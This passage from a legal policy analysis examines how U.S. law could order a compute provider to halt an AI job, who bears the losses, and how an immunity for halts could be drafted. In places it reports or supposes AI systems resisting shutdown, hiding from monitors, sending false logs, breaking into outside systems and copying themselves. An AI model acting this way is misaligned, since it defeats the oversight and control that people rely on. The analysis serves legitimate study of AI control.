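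Compensation is also uncertain when the Army destroys property to keep an enemy from using it. In December 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, American troops demolished the oil companies' storage terminals there. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the terminals. The Court compared the demolition to pulling down a house to stop a city fire from spreading, a loss for which the common law had long denied compensation. It also said no rigid rule could separate such losses from those the government must pay for, so the decision does not mean that an emergency always excuses payment.

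Later cases help claimants only somewhat. When the government physically appropriates property, including goods, it must generally pay, whatever its reasons. When it restricts how an owner uses property, courts usually weigh the economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the action, under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). A short order is hard to challenge under that test. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An owner ordered to stop for ten days would have to show something unusual about the order or its effect, such as a loss that lasted long after the order ended.

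### Communications facilities

Congress dealt with some of this uncertainty in advance for the communications industry. Under 47 U.S.C. § 606, the President may close communications facilities, have their equipment removed, or authorize a federal department to use or control them after proclaiming a war or threat of war. For radio, proclaiming certain other national emergencies is also enough. The government must pay "just compensation to the owners". The President determines the amount and certifies it to Congress for payment. An owner who thinks it too low receives 75 percent at once and may sue the United States for the rest.

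Suppose the Army takes over a telephone network for a month and the President sets compensation at $8 million. The owner, who thinks $12 million is fair, receives $6 million and can sue for the other $6 million. If the court decides that $10 million is fair, the owner collects another $4 million. The owner does not have to prove that a taking occurred, so the dispute is only about the amount.

The section may not promise payment for closures, though lawyers sometimes describe it as doing so. The promise of compensation comes at the end of a sentence, directly after the power to use or control a facility, and the payment procedure refers only to compensation for "such use or control". An owner whose station the President closed could argue that closure is the most complete form of control, or that the promise covers every power in the sentence. The government would answer that Congress listed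 closing separately, and that under *Central Eureka* an order to close does not ordinarily require payment. The government's reading fits the words better. Even this statute, then, may treat owners ordered to stop less favorably than those whose facilities the government takes over.

Section 606 also protects telecommunications carriers that give certain messages priority at the President's direction in wartime. They are exempt from civil and criminal penalties, obligations and liabilities for doing so. The statute provides no compensation for customers whose messages are delayed, so they are in the same position as the refinery.

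### Who would bear the $14.4 million and the other losses?

In the example of the compute provider ordered to stop an AI developer's job for ten days, assume that a statute bars all claims against the provider for damages or penalties arising from the halt but has no provision on compensation.

The provider loses $14.4 million in fees, less whatever it saves on electricity. *Central Eureka* makes a successful takings claim against the government unlikely, because the provider's position resembles that of the gold mines. The chips sit idle, the agency doesn't use them, and the provider has them back after ten days. If the agency instead ran its own programs on the chips, it would be using the provider's property, and the provider could ask for the chips' rental value, which at $3 per chip-hour is also $14.4 million. The provider's loss is the same in both cases, so it would be much better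 off if the government took the chips than if it only had them switched off.

The developer might lose far more than the fees if it misses a product launch. The immunity bars its claim against the provider, and *Omnia* gives the government a nearly complete defense. The developer would do no better if the agency requisitioned the chips, because the government would pay the provider, as their owner, and the developer, like Omnia, would be left with a contract that the requisition had made worthless.

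If the developer paid in advance, it also needs a refund. As with section 707, it is unclear whether a bar on "damages" covers refunds. If it does, the provider keeps $14.4 million for computing it never supplied, and the developer loses both that money and the business it would have done during the halt. That would be a strange result for an immunity meant to spare the provider a loss, so a court would have good reason to read "damages" as excluding refunds.

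The developer has a somewhat better argument against the government if the halt destroys part of its work. A training run that stops without saving its progress might lose several days of computing, which the developer may have paid for and cannot recover when the order ends. The developer could argue that the government destroyed its property rather than just delaying its plans. The government would rely on *Caltex*, but that case involved property that an advancing enemy army was about to capture. The comparison to *Caltex* would be strong if the training run were itself the danger, but much weaker if the agency only wanted to free electricity or chips for another purpose.

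The hospital has lost its scheduling software and has no contract with the provider. The government took none of the hospital's property, so its takings claim is weaker than the developer's. The hospital can ask its software vendor for a credit under their contract, but the vendor will say that the government order excuses it. Business-interruption insurance might cover some of the loss, although many policies require physical damage, and there was none here. The hospital has to absorb whatever it can't recover.

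The state health regulator cannot collect its fine. Since a fine is a punishment and not repayment, this leaves nobody out of pocket.

An injured patient is likely to bear the heaviest loss relative to her means. The provider's immunity bars her claim against it. She might still have a claim against the hospital for failing to have a backup system. But if the statute copied section 707's words "no person", the hospital could argue that it is immune too, because her injury resulted indirectly from the provider's compliance. She could try to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence claims against the government but excludes those over policy decisions or the careful execution of a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. She would probably have a case only if an official had made an ordinary careless mistake, such as typing the wrong account number.

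Her injury has no link to a medical countermeasure, so the PREP Act's program would not pay her. Her health insurance would cover some of her treatment. She and her family would bear the lost wages and the effects of a lasting disability, unless Congress had provided for people in her position.

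## Would existing law protect a provider that halted AI computing today?

No federal statute expressly lets an official stop a customer's AI job. To halt the job in the earlier example for ten days, an agency would have to use a power that Congress granted for another purpose, go to court, or persuade the compute provider to stop the job voluntarily. The provider's legal protection would depend on which of these the agency chose.

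| Route | Could it support a halt? | Would immunity follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation directive under the Defense Production Act | Probably, if the government needs the chips; doubtful if it only wants the job stopped | Yes against the developer's contract claim; unsettled for injuries |
| Grid order under section 202(c) | Probably not | Only from environmental law |
| Sanctions under IEEPA | Yes, if there is a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the job | Yes, for good-faith compliance |
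| Court injunction | Yes, if someone has a legal claim against the job | No statutory immunity, but a strong contract excuse |
| The provider's own contract | Often | No, but the contract limits what the customer can recover |

### A directive under the Defense Production Act

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the President allocate services and facilities as well as materials, and rented computing is plausibly a service performed in a facility. Under the Commerce Department's allocation rules, a "directive" can require a firm to take certain actions or refrain from them. For example, it can forbid the use of selected facilities or divert them to another purpose. An order to take 20,000 chips off the developer's job would fit that description.

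But allocation normally moves something scarce to a more important use. If the Army needs the chips for missile defense, the directive resembles the wartime order that closed gold mines to free miners for copper. An agency that only considers the job dangerous has no other use for the chips. It could argue that the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that stopping an AI system that is attacking hospitals qualifies. That argument is respectable, but no court has considered it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Campbell plant suggests that judges will not readily extend an emergency power over supply to a different problem.

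Commerce's rules also reserve allocation for cases where priority ratings would not secure enough supply for national defense, or would badly disrupt the rest of the economy. An agency worried about one dangerous computing job would struggle to fit its case to either condition. A new directive would also be possible only if Congress had renewed the section 101 powers.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects compliance with an order that a court later rejects, so the provider could defeat the developer's claim for lost profits even if the directive exceeded the agency's authority under section 101. The provider could lose that protection if a judge found that an order about dangerous software had too little to do with supply to count as an order under the Act. A written directive that cites the Act, identifies the computing job to be halted and explains the defense need would make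 that finding much less likely.

The law is unsettled on whether section 707 would also bar an injured patient's claim. The provider would have a fairly good argument that it does if stopping the job necessarily took down the hospital's software, but a poor one if the provider could have kept that software running.

### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon has already threatened to use the Act against an AI developer, though to obtain a service rather than stop one. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth said the Pentagon would either cut ties with the company and declare it a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Act to make it tailor its model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted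 Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the same threats, citing people familiar with the matter. A senior Pentagon official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said the military would use Anthropic's tools whether or not the company wanted it to.

These accounts are good evidence that officials made the threat, but none describes an order, so they don't show whether a court would have upheld one.

Such an order would have met resistance. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its models. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a firm may reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were among its usual terms, and that a model tailored for the military was not a product it sold. The government could have tried to avoid those rules with a direct presidential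 order. It would then have had to show that the power to make a firm accept contracts includes the power to make it redesign its product.

Section 707 would probably have protected Anthropic from claims by commercial customers whose computing capacity it moved to the military, but perhaps not from claims by someone injured through the military's use of the model.

The government could place a similar rated order with a compute provider if a developer needed more chips to serve the military, and the provider might have to stop another customer's job to fill it. That customer would be in the same position as the refinery that lost its valves to the Navy, and section 707 protects a provider best in that situation. Its protection is less certain when the halt is the government's whole aim rather than a by-product of supplying the government.

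### Cutting the power

Section 202(c) is a poor fit for a shutdown, and the Energy Department's orders on data centers have so far only called on their backup generators. Grid operators can already cut off customers when supply runs short. One of the data center orders, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), refers to a reliability standard that requires operators to plan for these cutoffs. But an operator that cut off a data center when power was ample would be using this authority for something other than keeping the grid stable.

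In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether the United States could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. In their view, the realistic legal route is through the courts if private firms will not act voluntarily. They also judged the legal powers for ordering a data center disconnected from the internet to be ill-suited, untested or both.

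Their conclusion about electricity is mainly about speed, and the wording of section 202(c) supports it, but it does not mean that a halt is legally impossible. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that officials might eventually obtain a court order to disconnect a data center, but perhaps too late to stop the system from copying itself elsewhere.

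### Sanctions and export controls

IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, offers the best immunity of any existing route, but it requires a foreign link. The threat the President identifies must come at least substantially from abroad, and the power to block property covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has rented the 20,000 chips through a shell company. The Treasury could block the shell company's property, and the provider would then have to stop serving the company. After *Nia*, good-faith immunity would probably also protect the provider if it suspended a second account that appeared to belong to the same customer while it checked the account's ownership.

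IEEPA does not apply if the developer is an American company with American owners and its own model has begun to attack hospitals, however serious the danger. A foreign minority investor might supply the foreign property interest that IEEPA requires, but the President would still have to find a threat from abroad.

The Act also does not let the President regulate the exchange of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked restrictions that would have stopped American companies from hosting TikTok. A foreign developer whose model mainly produces text could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker against an order to stop a training run, because no one is yet getting information from an unfinished model.

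Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that around June 2026 the Commerce Department used another kind of trade restriction, export controls, to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Export controls mostly govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a computation that an American firm runs for itself in the United States. They also usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so a provider that suspended a customer under that law could not assume that IEEPA's immunity applied.

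### A court order

If someone shows that the job is violating the law, a federal judge can halt it within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order. The judge can do this without hearing the other side if the harm would happen before they could be heard. The order can last up to 14 days, so it could cover the whole ten-day halt, and the judge may extend it.

Courts have done something similar with botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. In 2011 Microsoft obtained an order under which federal marshals helped it seize servers controlling the Rustock botnet from several American hosting companies. The provider in the example might be in the same position as those companies, having done nothing wrong itself but owning machines that someone else was using to cause harm. A judge can also use the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders necessary to support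 their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The FBI had to pay the company.

Controlling thousands of hijacked computers is plainly illegal, which made the botnet cases easier to bring than an AI case may be. If the developer's model is breaking into hospital systems, the hospitals or the Justice Department can sue under computer-crime law. If officials only fear that a training run will produce a dangerous model, the developer may not have broken any law, and the judge would then have nothing to enjoin. In that case, a statute that gives an agency power to act on a risk is more useful than a lawsuit.

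No statute makes a private firm immune for obeying an injunction, but the firm has strong arguments against liability. A person bound by an injunction must generally obey it, even if it is wrong, until a court changes it. In *GTE Sylvania v. Consumers Union* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency had not improperly withheld documents when an injunction prohibited their release. A court would be similarly reluctant to penalize a provider for a halt that another court had ordered. If the developer sued, the provider would also have the common-law excuse for obeying government orders.

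The hospital would have trouble showing that the provider was negligent in obeying a judge. It could still sue over anything the provider did beyond what the judge ordered.

A developer halted by an injunction may also be able to recover some of its losses. A private party that asks for a temporary order must normally post a bond, and a party wrongly restrained can recover its losses from that bond. If a bank obtained the order and posted $10 million, a developer that turned out to have done nothing wrong could claim up to that amount. The federal government does not have to post a bond, so the developer would have no bond to claim against if the Justice Department had brought the case.

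### Stopping the job under the provider's own contract

The provider may not need a government order to halt computing. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer, and they limit what the customer can recover if the suspension was a mistake.

In 2025, Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement allowed the company to suspend a customer immediately on notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk to the service or any third party. It could also suspend a customer whose use might expose Amazon or others to liability. Google Cloud's standard terms that year allowed immediate suspension if Google reasonably believed it necessary to protect its services or other customers, or to comply with the law. Google had to lift the suspension once the reason for it had passed.

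Amazon's wording lets a provider halt computing in more situations. If the developer's model is attacking a hospital unconnected to the provider, the hospital is a "third party", so Amazon's clause applies. Google's clause, read alone, is about Google's own services and customers, so Google would probably have to rely on its separate rules against using the service to harm others. An informal request from an agency fits neither clause well. Google would need a law that required the halt, and Amazon would need to find that the job itself posed a risk, apart from the agency's request.

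In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon used its power to suspend service and stopped hosting the social network Parler. Parler sued and asked a federal judge in Seattle to restore the service. She refused, partly because the agreement let Amazon act immediately when a customer had broken its rules, and Parler had not shown that it was likely to win. The decision helps a provider whose customer is clearly misusing the service, but it is less useful when the customer has followed the rules and officials are worried about what its model might do next.

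Even if the suspension was not justified, both companies' terms excluded the customer's lost profits and capped most claims at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the developer had paid $150 million in that time and lost $60 million in profit by missing a product launch. The claim would be well below the cap, but the exclusion of lost profits would bar all of it.

The contract may also reduce the provider's own loss, which immunity does not. Under Amazon's terms, a suspended customer still owed any charges that built up during the suspension. A developer that paid by the hour would owe nothing for ten idle days, but one that had reserved the chips for a year might have to keep paying. The developer would then bear much of the $14.4 million.

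These limits do not cover every claim. California law governs Google's terms and does not let a party use a contract to limit its liability for willful injury, although it generally allows limits on damages for an ordinary breach. The limits also bind only the provider's own customers. The vendor of the hospital's software probably accepted the same terms, which would limit its claim, but the hospital and its patient did not accept them.

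Amazon's force majeure clause listed acts and orders of government. Google's covered circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control, and its examples included natural disasters and war but not government orders. Courts read such clauses narrowly, so a provider with Google's wording would do better to rely on its right to suspend for legal reasons.

The largest AI developers negotiate terms when they commit to billions of dollars of computing, and may have removed the provider's right to suspend them without warning or obtained a higher liability cap. A small customer's contract may protect the provider almost as well as a statute would, at least against claims by that customer. For the customers whose jobs an agency is most likely to want to halt, the provider's protection depends on contracts that are mostly confidential.

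### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an express power that existing law lacks. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order certain companies to restrict or shut down their AI systems, according to the text that Representative Ted Lieu posted, dated July 13, 2026. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23.

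The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. At the example's price of $3 per chip-hour, the developer's 20,000 chips cost $1.44 million a day, so the cost of training a model on them alone would pass $100 million on the 70th day. The company must also operate the system, or a larger system that includes it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The department would update these definitions every year.

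The bill therefore does not cover a developer that has trained a powerful model but not released it. It also does not cover a compute provider that only rents out chips, because the provider neither operates the customer's model nor offers it to anyone. A cloud company that sells access to AI models might be covered for those models if it earned enough from them, but not for a training run that a customer carries out on the company's hardware.

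Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, including reducing a model's computing power. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behavior by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

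That last term is very broad. A customer-service program that gives refunds because it has learned to please customers is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main check is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. But the bill allows an order only after an incident has happened, so an official with strong evidence that a system will attack tomorrow would need to find some earlier concealment or disobedience to justify an order today.

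The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency notes that the bill does not give the department direct access to anyone's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify, for example by inspecting the site.

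### Penalties and appeals

A company that violated the bill's general requirements would face civil penalties of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day, so ignoring a ten-day order could cost $200 million. The department would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty.

A company that objects to an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. If the Secretary ordered a ten-day halt and took the full five days to decide, the company would get an answer after about a week, and the halt would probably end before a court ruled. Only the company that received the order could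 use this process, not its customers or a compute provider whose machines stood idle as a result.

### No protection for those who obey

The bill provides no immunity, indemnity or compensation. The developer's good faith would count only as one factor in setting a penalty under the bill. If a company that had built its business on the developer's model sued over a ten-day shutdown, the developer would have to rely on its contract and the common-law excuse for obeying government orders. A person injured because a medical service lost access to the model could sue for negligence, and the developer would then argue that the federal order preempted state law. Unlike section 707, the bill does not protect compliance with an order that later proves invalid. If the D.C. Circuit set the order aside, the preemption argument would be hard to sustain.

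The compute provider would be worse off than the developer. If the developer's shutdown mechanism failed and an official asked the provider to switch off the machines, the provider would be acting on a request rather than an order, because the bill authorizes orders only to covered companies. A developer that made the same request could hardly complain afterward, but the hospital still could.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case that would expose this gap. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data center. The resulting AI agent breaks into hospitals and utilities and sends the firm false logs. Under the bill, the firm might earn too little to be covered. The developer could be covered because of its other business, but it has no control over this copy. The data center's operator could stop the agent,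 but it is the only company of the three that the Secretary could not order to act.

### Status and criticism

On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027. It may have better prospects there because House Democrats will be in the majority and have elected Lieu as their caucus chair.

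One criticism is that the bill may not cover the incident that made it urgent. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

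The department may be able to overcome the exclusion for testing. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the department could argue that an agent inside another company's systems has left any such environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the developer could argue that the exclusion still applies. The limit to released systems is harder to overcome. The Secretary would have no power to issue an order for an unreleased model, even if the agent were still inside Hugging Face's systems.

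More generally, Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. The Kill Switch Act partly meets that objection by requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown capability and letting officials inspect it. However, it places that capability entirely with the developer or operator, and a shutdown by the data center matters most when they cannot or will not act.

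Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not fill the gap in protection. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure and outside audits, but a customer's claim for breach of contract or a patient's claim for negligence would not depend on those duties.

California came closer to dealing with compute providers. Besides regulating developers, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train the most expensive models, and to be able to promptly shut down the resources those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, the AI safety law that California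 adopted in 2025, contains neither requirement for operators.

SB 1047 would have ensured that the provider in the example could stop the developer's job, but it did not create an emergency order specifying when the provider had to do so. A provider that used its shutdown capability because an official had telephoned would still have needed a contractual right to suspend the developer.

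## How could an immunity for halting AI computing be written?

A law on halting AI computing must both create a power to order a halt and specify who may sue afterward. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes emergency legislation to create that power. An agency could order compute providers and others to interrupt a specified activity of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) when serious harm is imminent. Each order would state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need. Anyone affected could seek prompt review.

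Legislators have also proposed immunities, but for harm that AI products cause. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025) would protect certain AI developers from civil suits. According to PYMNTS, developers would first have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model and its limits. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit suits over disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Neither bill is aimed at a provider that stops a customer's job on government orders. The AI Kill Switch Act creates a shutdown order but has no immunity clause.

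Drafters therefore have to assemble an immunity for halts from older statutes. The drafting choices and model clauses below are inferred from those statutes, except where a named author proposed them.

### Does a provider need immunity to act quickly?

The usual argument for immunity is that fear of lawsuits makes firms slow to obey. Delay could be harmful because, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes, shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward while they are confined to data centers, and much harder once they have spread to other machines such as personal computers. If a provider's lawyers spend six hours reading the customer's contract, the systems might spread before the provider acts.

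There is little evidence that lawsuits cause such delays. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a study of how AI developers should respond to dangerous models, warns that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it, and suggests that they may need extra support. But the drawbacks of withdrawal it lists include disruption for users, damage to the developer's reputation and the risk of falling behind less careful competitors, and immunity would do little to reduce these.

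By contrast, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic objected to the directive but obeyed it. The directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so it is unclear whether any immunity applied.

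Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Among incidents with AI agents and similarly autonomous systems where a stop was possible but missing, the technical means were lacking in 30 and legal authority in only five. In some other incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. Cases where a firm feared lawsuits would fall into this category, but the classification does not separate them from cases where the firm was indifferent.

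A firm that risks a large penalty for refusing already has a good reason to obey. Immunity probably makes the most difference to how quickly a firm complies when the threat of a penalty is weak, because an official has only made a request, the order is ambiguous, or the firm doubts that the order is lawful.

The fairness argument is stronger, and it does not depend on delay. A provider that has no lawful choice should not have to pay for the government's decision. It justifies immunity only for what the order left the provider no choice about, such as stopping the job, and not for everything the provider did at the time.

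### What immunity would cost

The most direct objection comes from *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), a response to a California working group on AI policy. It gives the views of staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, and not those of the institute. Safe harbors protect a company from suits if it meets certain conditions. The comments on liability call them a risky strategy while nobody knows how large the risks of AI are or which precautions work. A protected company would have much less reason to take any precaution that the law did not expressly require.

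The objection also applies to compute providers. A provider that can never be sued over a halt has little reason to keep a hospital's software on separate machines from an experimental training run, or to practice stopping one job without disturbing the rest.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that innovative technologies, such as COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers, have very often had limited exposure to tort suits. That may be a reason to protect AI developers, but it has little bearing on halts, which are not meant to encourage investment. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, does not focus on making AI companies liable for harm. If liability matters less to AI safety than its supporters think, limiting it does less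 harm. But whether a data center was careless in cutting off a hospital is an ordinary negligence question, which courts have long experience deciding.

A better reply is that Weil and colleagues opposed a broader protection, which would shield AI companies from claims over their own systems in exchange for light duties such as transparency. An immunity for halts would leave the developer fully liable for whatever its model did before the halt.

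Their reasoning also helps show where the immunity should stop. They favor liability partly because it leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which usually know best what will work. Once an agency has ordered a halt, the provider no longer chooses whether to stop the job, so the threat of a suit can improve only how the provider stops it. They also argue that companies can divide risks among themselves by contract, but that injured outsiders cannot. A developer can negotiate over what happens if the government halts its work, but a hospital patient cannot, so barring the patient's claim needs a better justification than barring the developer's.

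Immunity could also lead to halts that are too broad or too long. If neither the agency nor the provider pays for the harm, neither has a financial reason to spare the hospital. The provider loses fees while its chips are idle, but that loss gives it a reason to protect its largest customers, and the hospital's software vendor may pay it very little. The orders for the Campbell coal plant show how long an agency can keep issuing orders when others pay for them.

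The last objection is that immunity would leave victims unpaid. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* argues that people injured by AI products need to be able to hold the companies accountable. Public compensation would pay people hurt by a halt, but it would not make the provider more careful unless the provider could still lose something.

These arguments favor a limited immunity that fully protects the decision to obey and gives less protection to how the provider carries out the order. If the immunity bars claims by people who never dealt with the provider, it should give them another source of payment.

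### The people and acts to protect

If Congress copied the word "person" from section 707 of the Defense Production Act, the immunity might protect even a hospital sued by its patient. The PREP Act's list of covered persons is more predictable, but a list can leave someone out. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt a running AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and different firms often control them. A list that named only compute providers would leave out a utility ordered to cut the power. Congress could avoid both problems by protecting whoever receives an order, along with the employees and contractors who carry it out.

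Section 707's phrase "act or failure to act" would cover stopping a job, but a halt also involves saving data and restarting. The provider may have promised to delete the customer's files by a certain date, and an order to preserve them would make it break that promise. Preservation is worth covering in the immunity because investigators will want to know what the system did. Perez warns that even a power cut can destroy or corrupt the logs.

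Immunity for keeping files should not cover opening them or handing them over. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government may be conducting an unconstitutional search when it compels access to customers' data through a compute provider, particularly if the customer has encrypted the data. Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider must preserve records for 90 days at the government's request while officials seek a court order or other legal process to obtain them. A law on halting AI computing could separate preservation from disclosure in the same way.

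The immunity would need to cover restarting explicitly, because a provider that restarts a job is no longer complying with an order to stop it. The PREP Act's extra period for winding down is the nearest model, but a fixed period may be too simple. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's models. After training a filter that blocked this method, Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on July 1. A provider might likewise have to restart a job at reduced scale while officials checked it. If the order set out those stages, the immunity could cover each of them.

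### A written order or a request

It is unclear whether section 707 protects firms that act on an informal request. An immunity that covered certain requests, as the Stored Communications Act does, would encourage voluntary help, which can be valuable. When the Conficker computer worm spread from late 2008, antivirus companies, internet domain registries and others worked together to contain it. One participant, whom Perez quotes, said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

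But giving providers immunity when they act on a mere request would let officials halt lawful computing without taking responsibility for the decision. The developer would have no order to challenge in court and could not sue the provider. Under a South Korean law that Perez describes, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Such a request is effectively an order, so attaching immunity to it would be reasonable. Perez doubts that the Korean system could cope with an actual emergency, because so many officials hold the power and no dedicated institution supports them.

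Congress could make orders almost as fast as requests by letting a few named officials give them orally and confirm them in writing soon afterward. Federal wiretap law similarly lets designated officials start listening in certain emergencies before they have a court order, if they apply for one within 48 hours.

Oral orders create a risk of fraud. Perez argues that any stop command needs authentication, because a system that obeys any plausible request is as easy to hijack as to halt. Section 707's wording would not protect a provider that obeyed an impostor, since there was never an order. A good-faith rule like the one in the Stored Communications Act would protect it. The rule could require the provider to check the order through a channel agreed with the agency beforehand, so that an engineer would not have to judge whether a caller was genuine.

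### Claims, invalid orders and misconduct

Copying "damages or penalties" from section 707 would also copy the dispute over whether the phrase covers physical injuries. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act and the PREP Act are more specific, and a law on halts could list the claims it bars. Contract claims by the halted customer are the easiest to justify barring. The list could also include fines for violations that the order made unavoidable, so that a provider would not have to choose which of two agencies to obey. It should leave out refund claims, because barring them would give the provider a windfall, and antitrust claims, in case the provider stops a competitor's job.

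Any such immunity needs to protect firms that obey an order a court later rejects, since a ten-day halt will normally be over before a court rules. Section 202(c)(5) is a better model than section 707 because it is clearer about when protection ends. But the Campbell case exposed its weakness. An agency can issue a new order on grounds that a court has just rejected, and the firm that obeys is probably protected again. Congress could forbid the agency to renew an order on rejected grounds without a court's permission. Taking away the firm's immunity would be a poor remedy, since the firm would then have to decide whether the new grounds were different enough from the rejected ones.

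The PREP Act's exception for misconduct is so narrow that copying it would protect almost any halt, and section 707 has no such exception. Section 215A has an exception for gross negligence, so it protects honest mistakes but not extreme carelessness. A provider that cut power to a whole cluster without checking who else was using it would probably lose protection. The same provider would probably lose protection under the Illinois bill's exception for reckless conduct, but recklessness usually requires that the provider knew of the risk or that the risk was obvious. A provider that had never found out what its machines were running might therefore keep its immunity under the Illinois bill but lose it under section 215A.

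### Keeping the halt narrow and short

Section 707 protects even indirect results of compliance, so it gives a provider no reason to limit a halt, but Section 202(c) protects only what is "necessary to comply". The Anthropic case suggests that this wording could be too strict in an emergency. The directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An American customer could argue that cutting her off was not necessary to comply, and Anthropic could answer that it had no narrower method available in 90 minutes.

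"Reasonably necessary in the time allowed" would handle that case better, but it would also reward a provider that had built only a switch for the whole building. Requiring providers to prepare would remedy this. Perez proposes an interruption plan, made before an AI agent goes into use, that would bind every party needed to stop it. A provider that ignored its plan could then lose its immunity. The plan could include milder measures than a complete stop. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers can reduce a job's resources as well as turn it off.

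The agency should have duties too. The U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act would make the Secretary of Homeland Security consider, when writing rules, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup system. A law on halts could require the agency to consider both questions before each order. Section 215A's 15-day limit suits a computing job better than section 202(c)'s 90-day limit, and Congress could also cap the number of renewals, which neither section does.

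### Compensation

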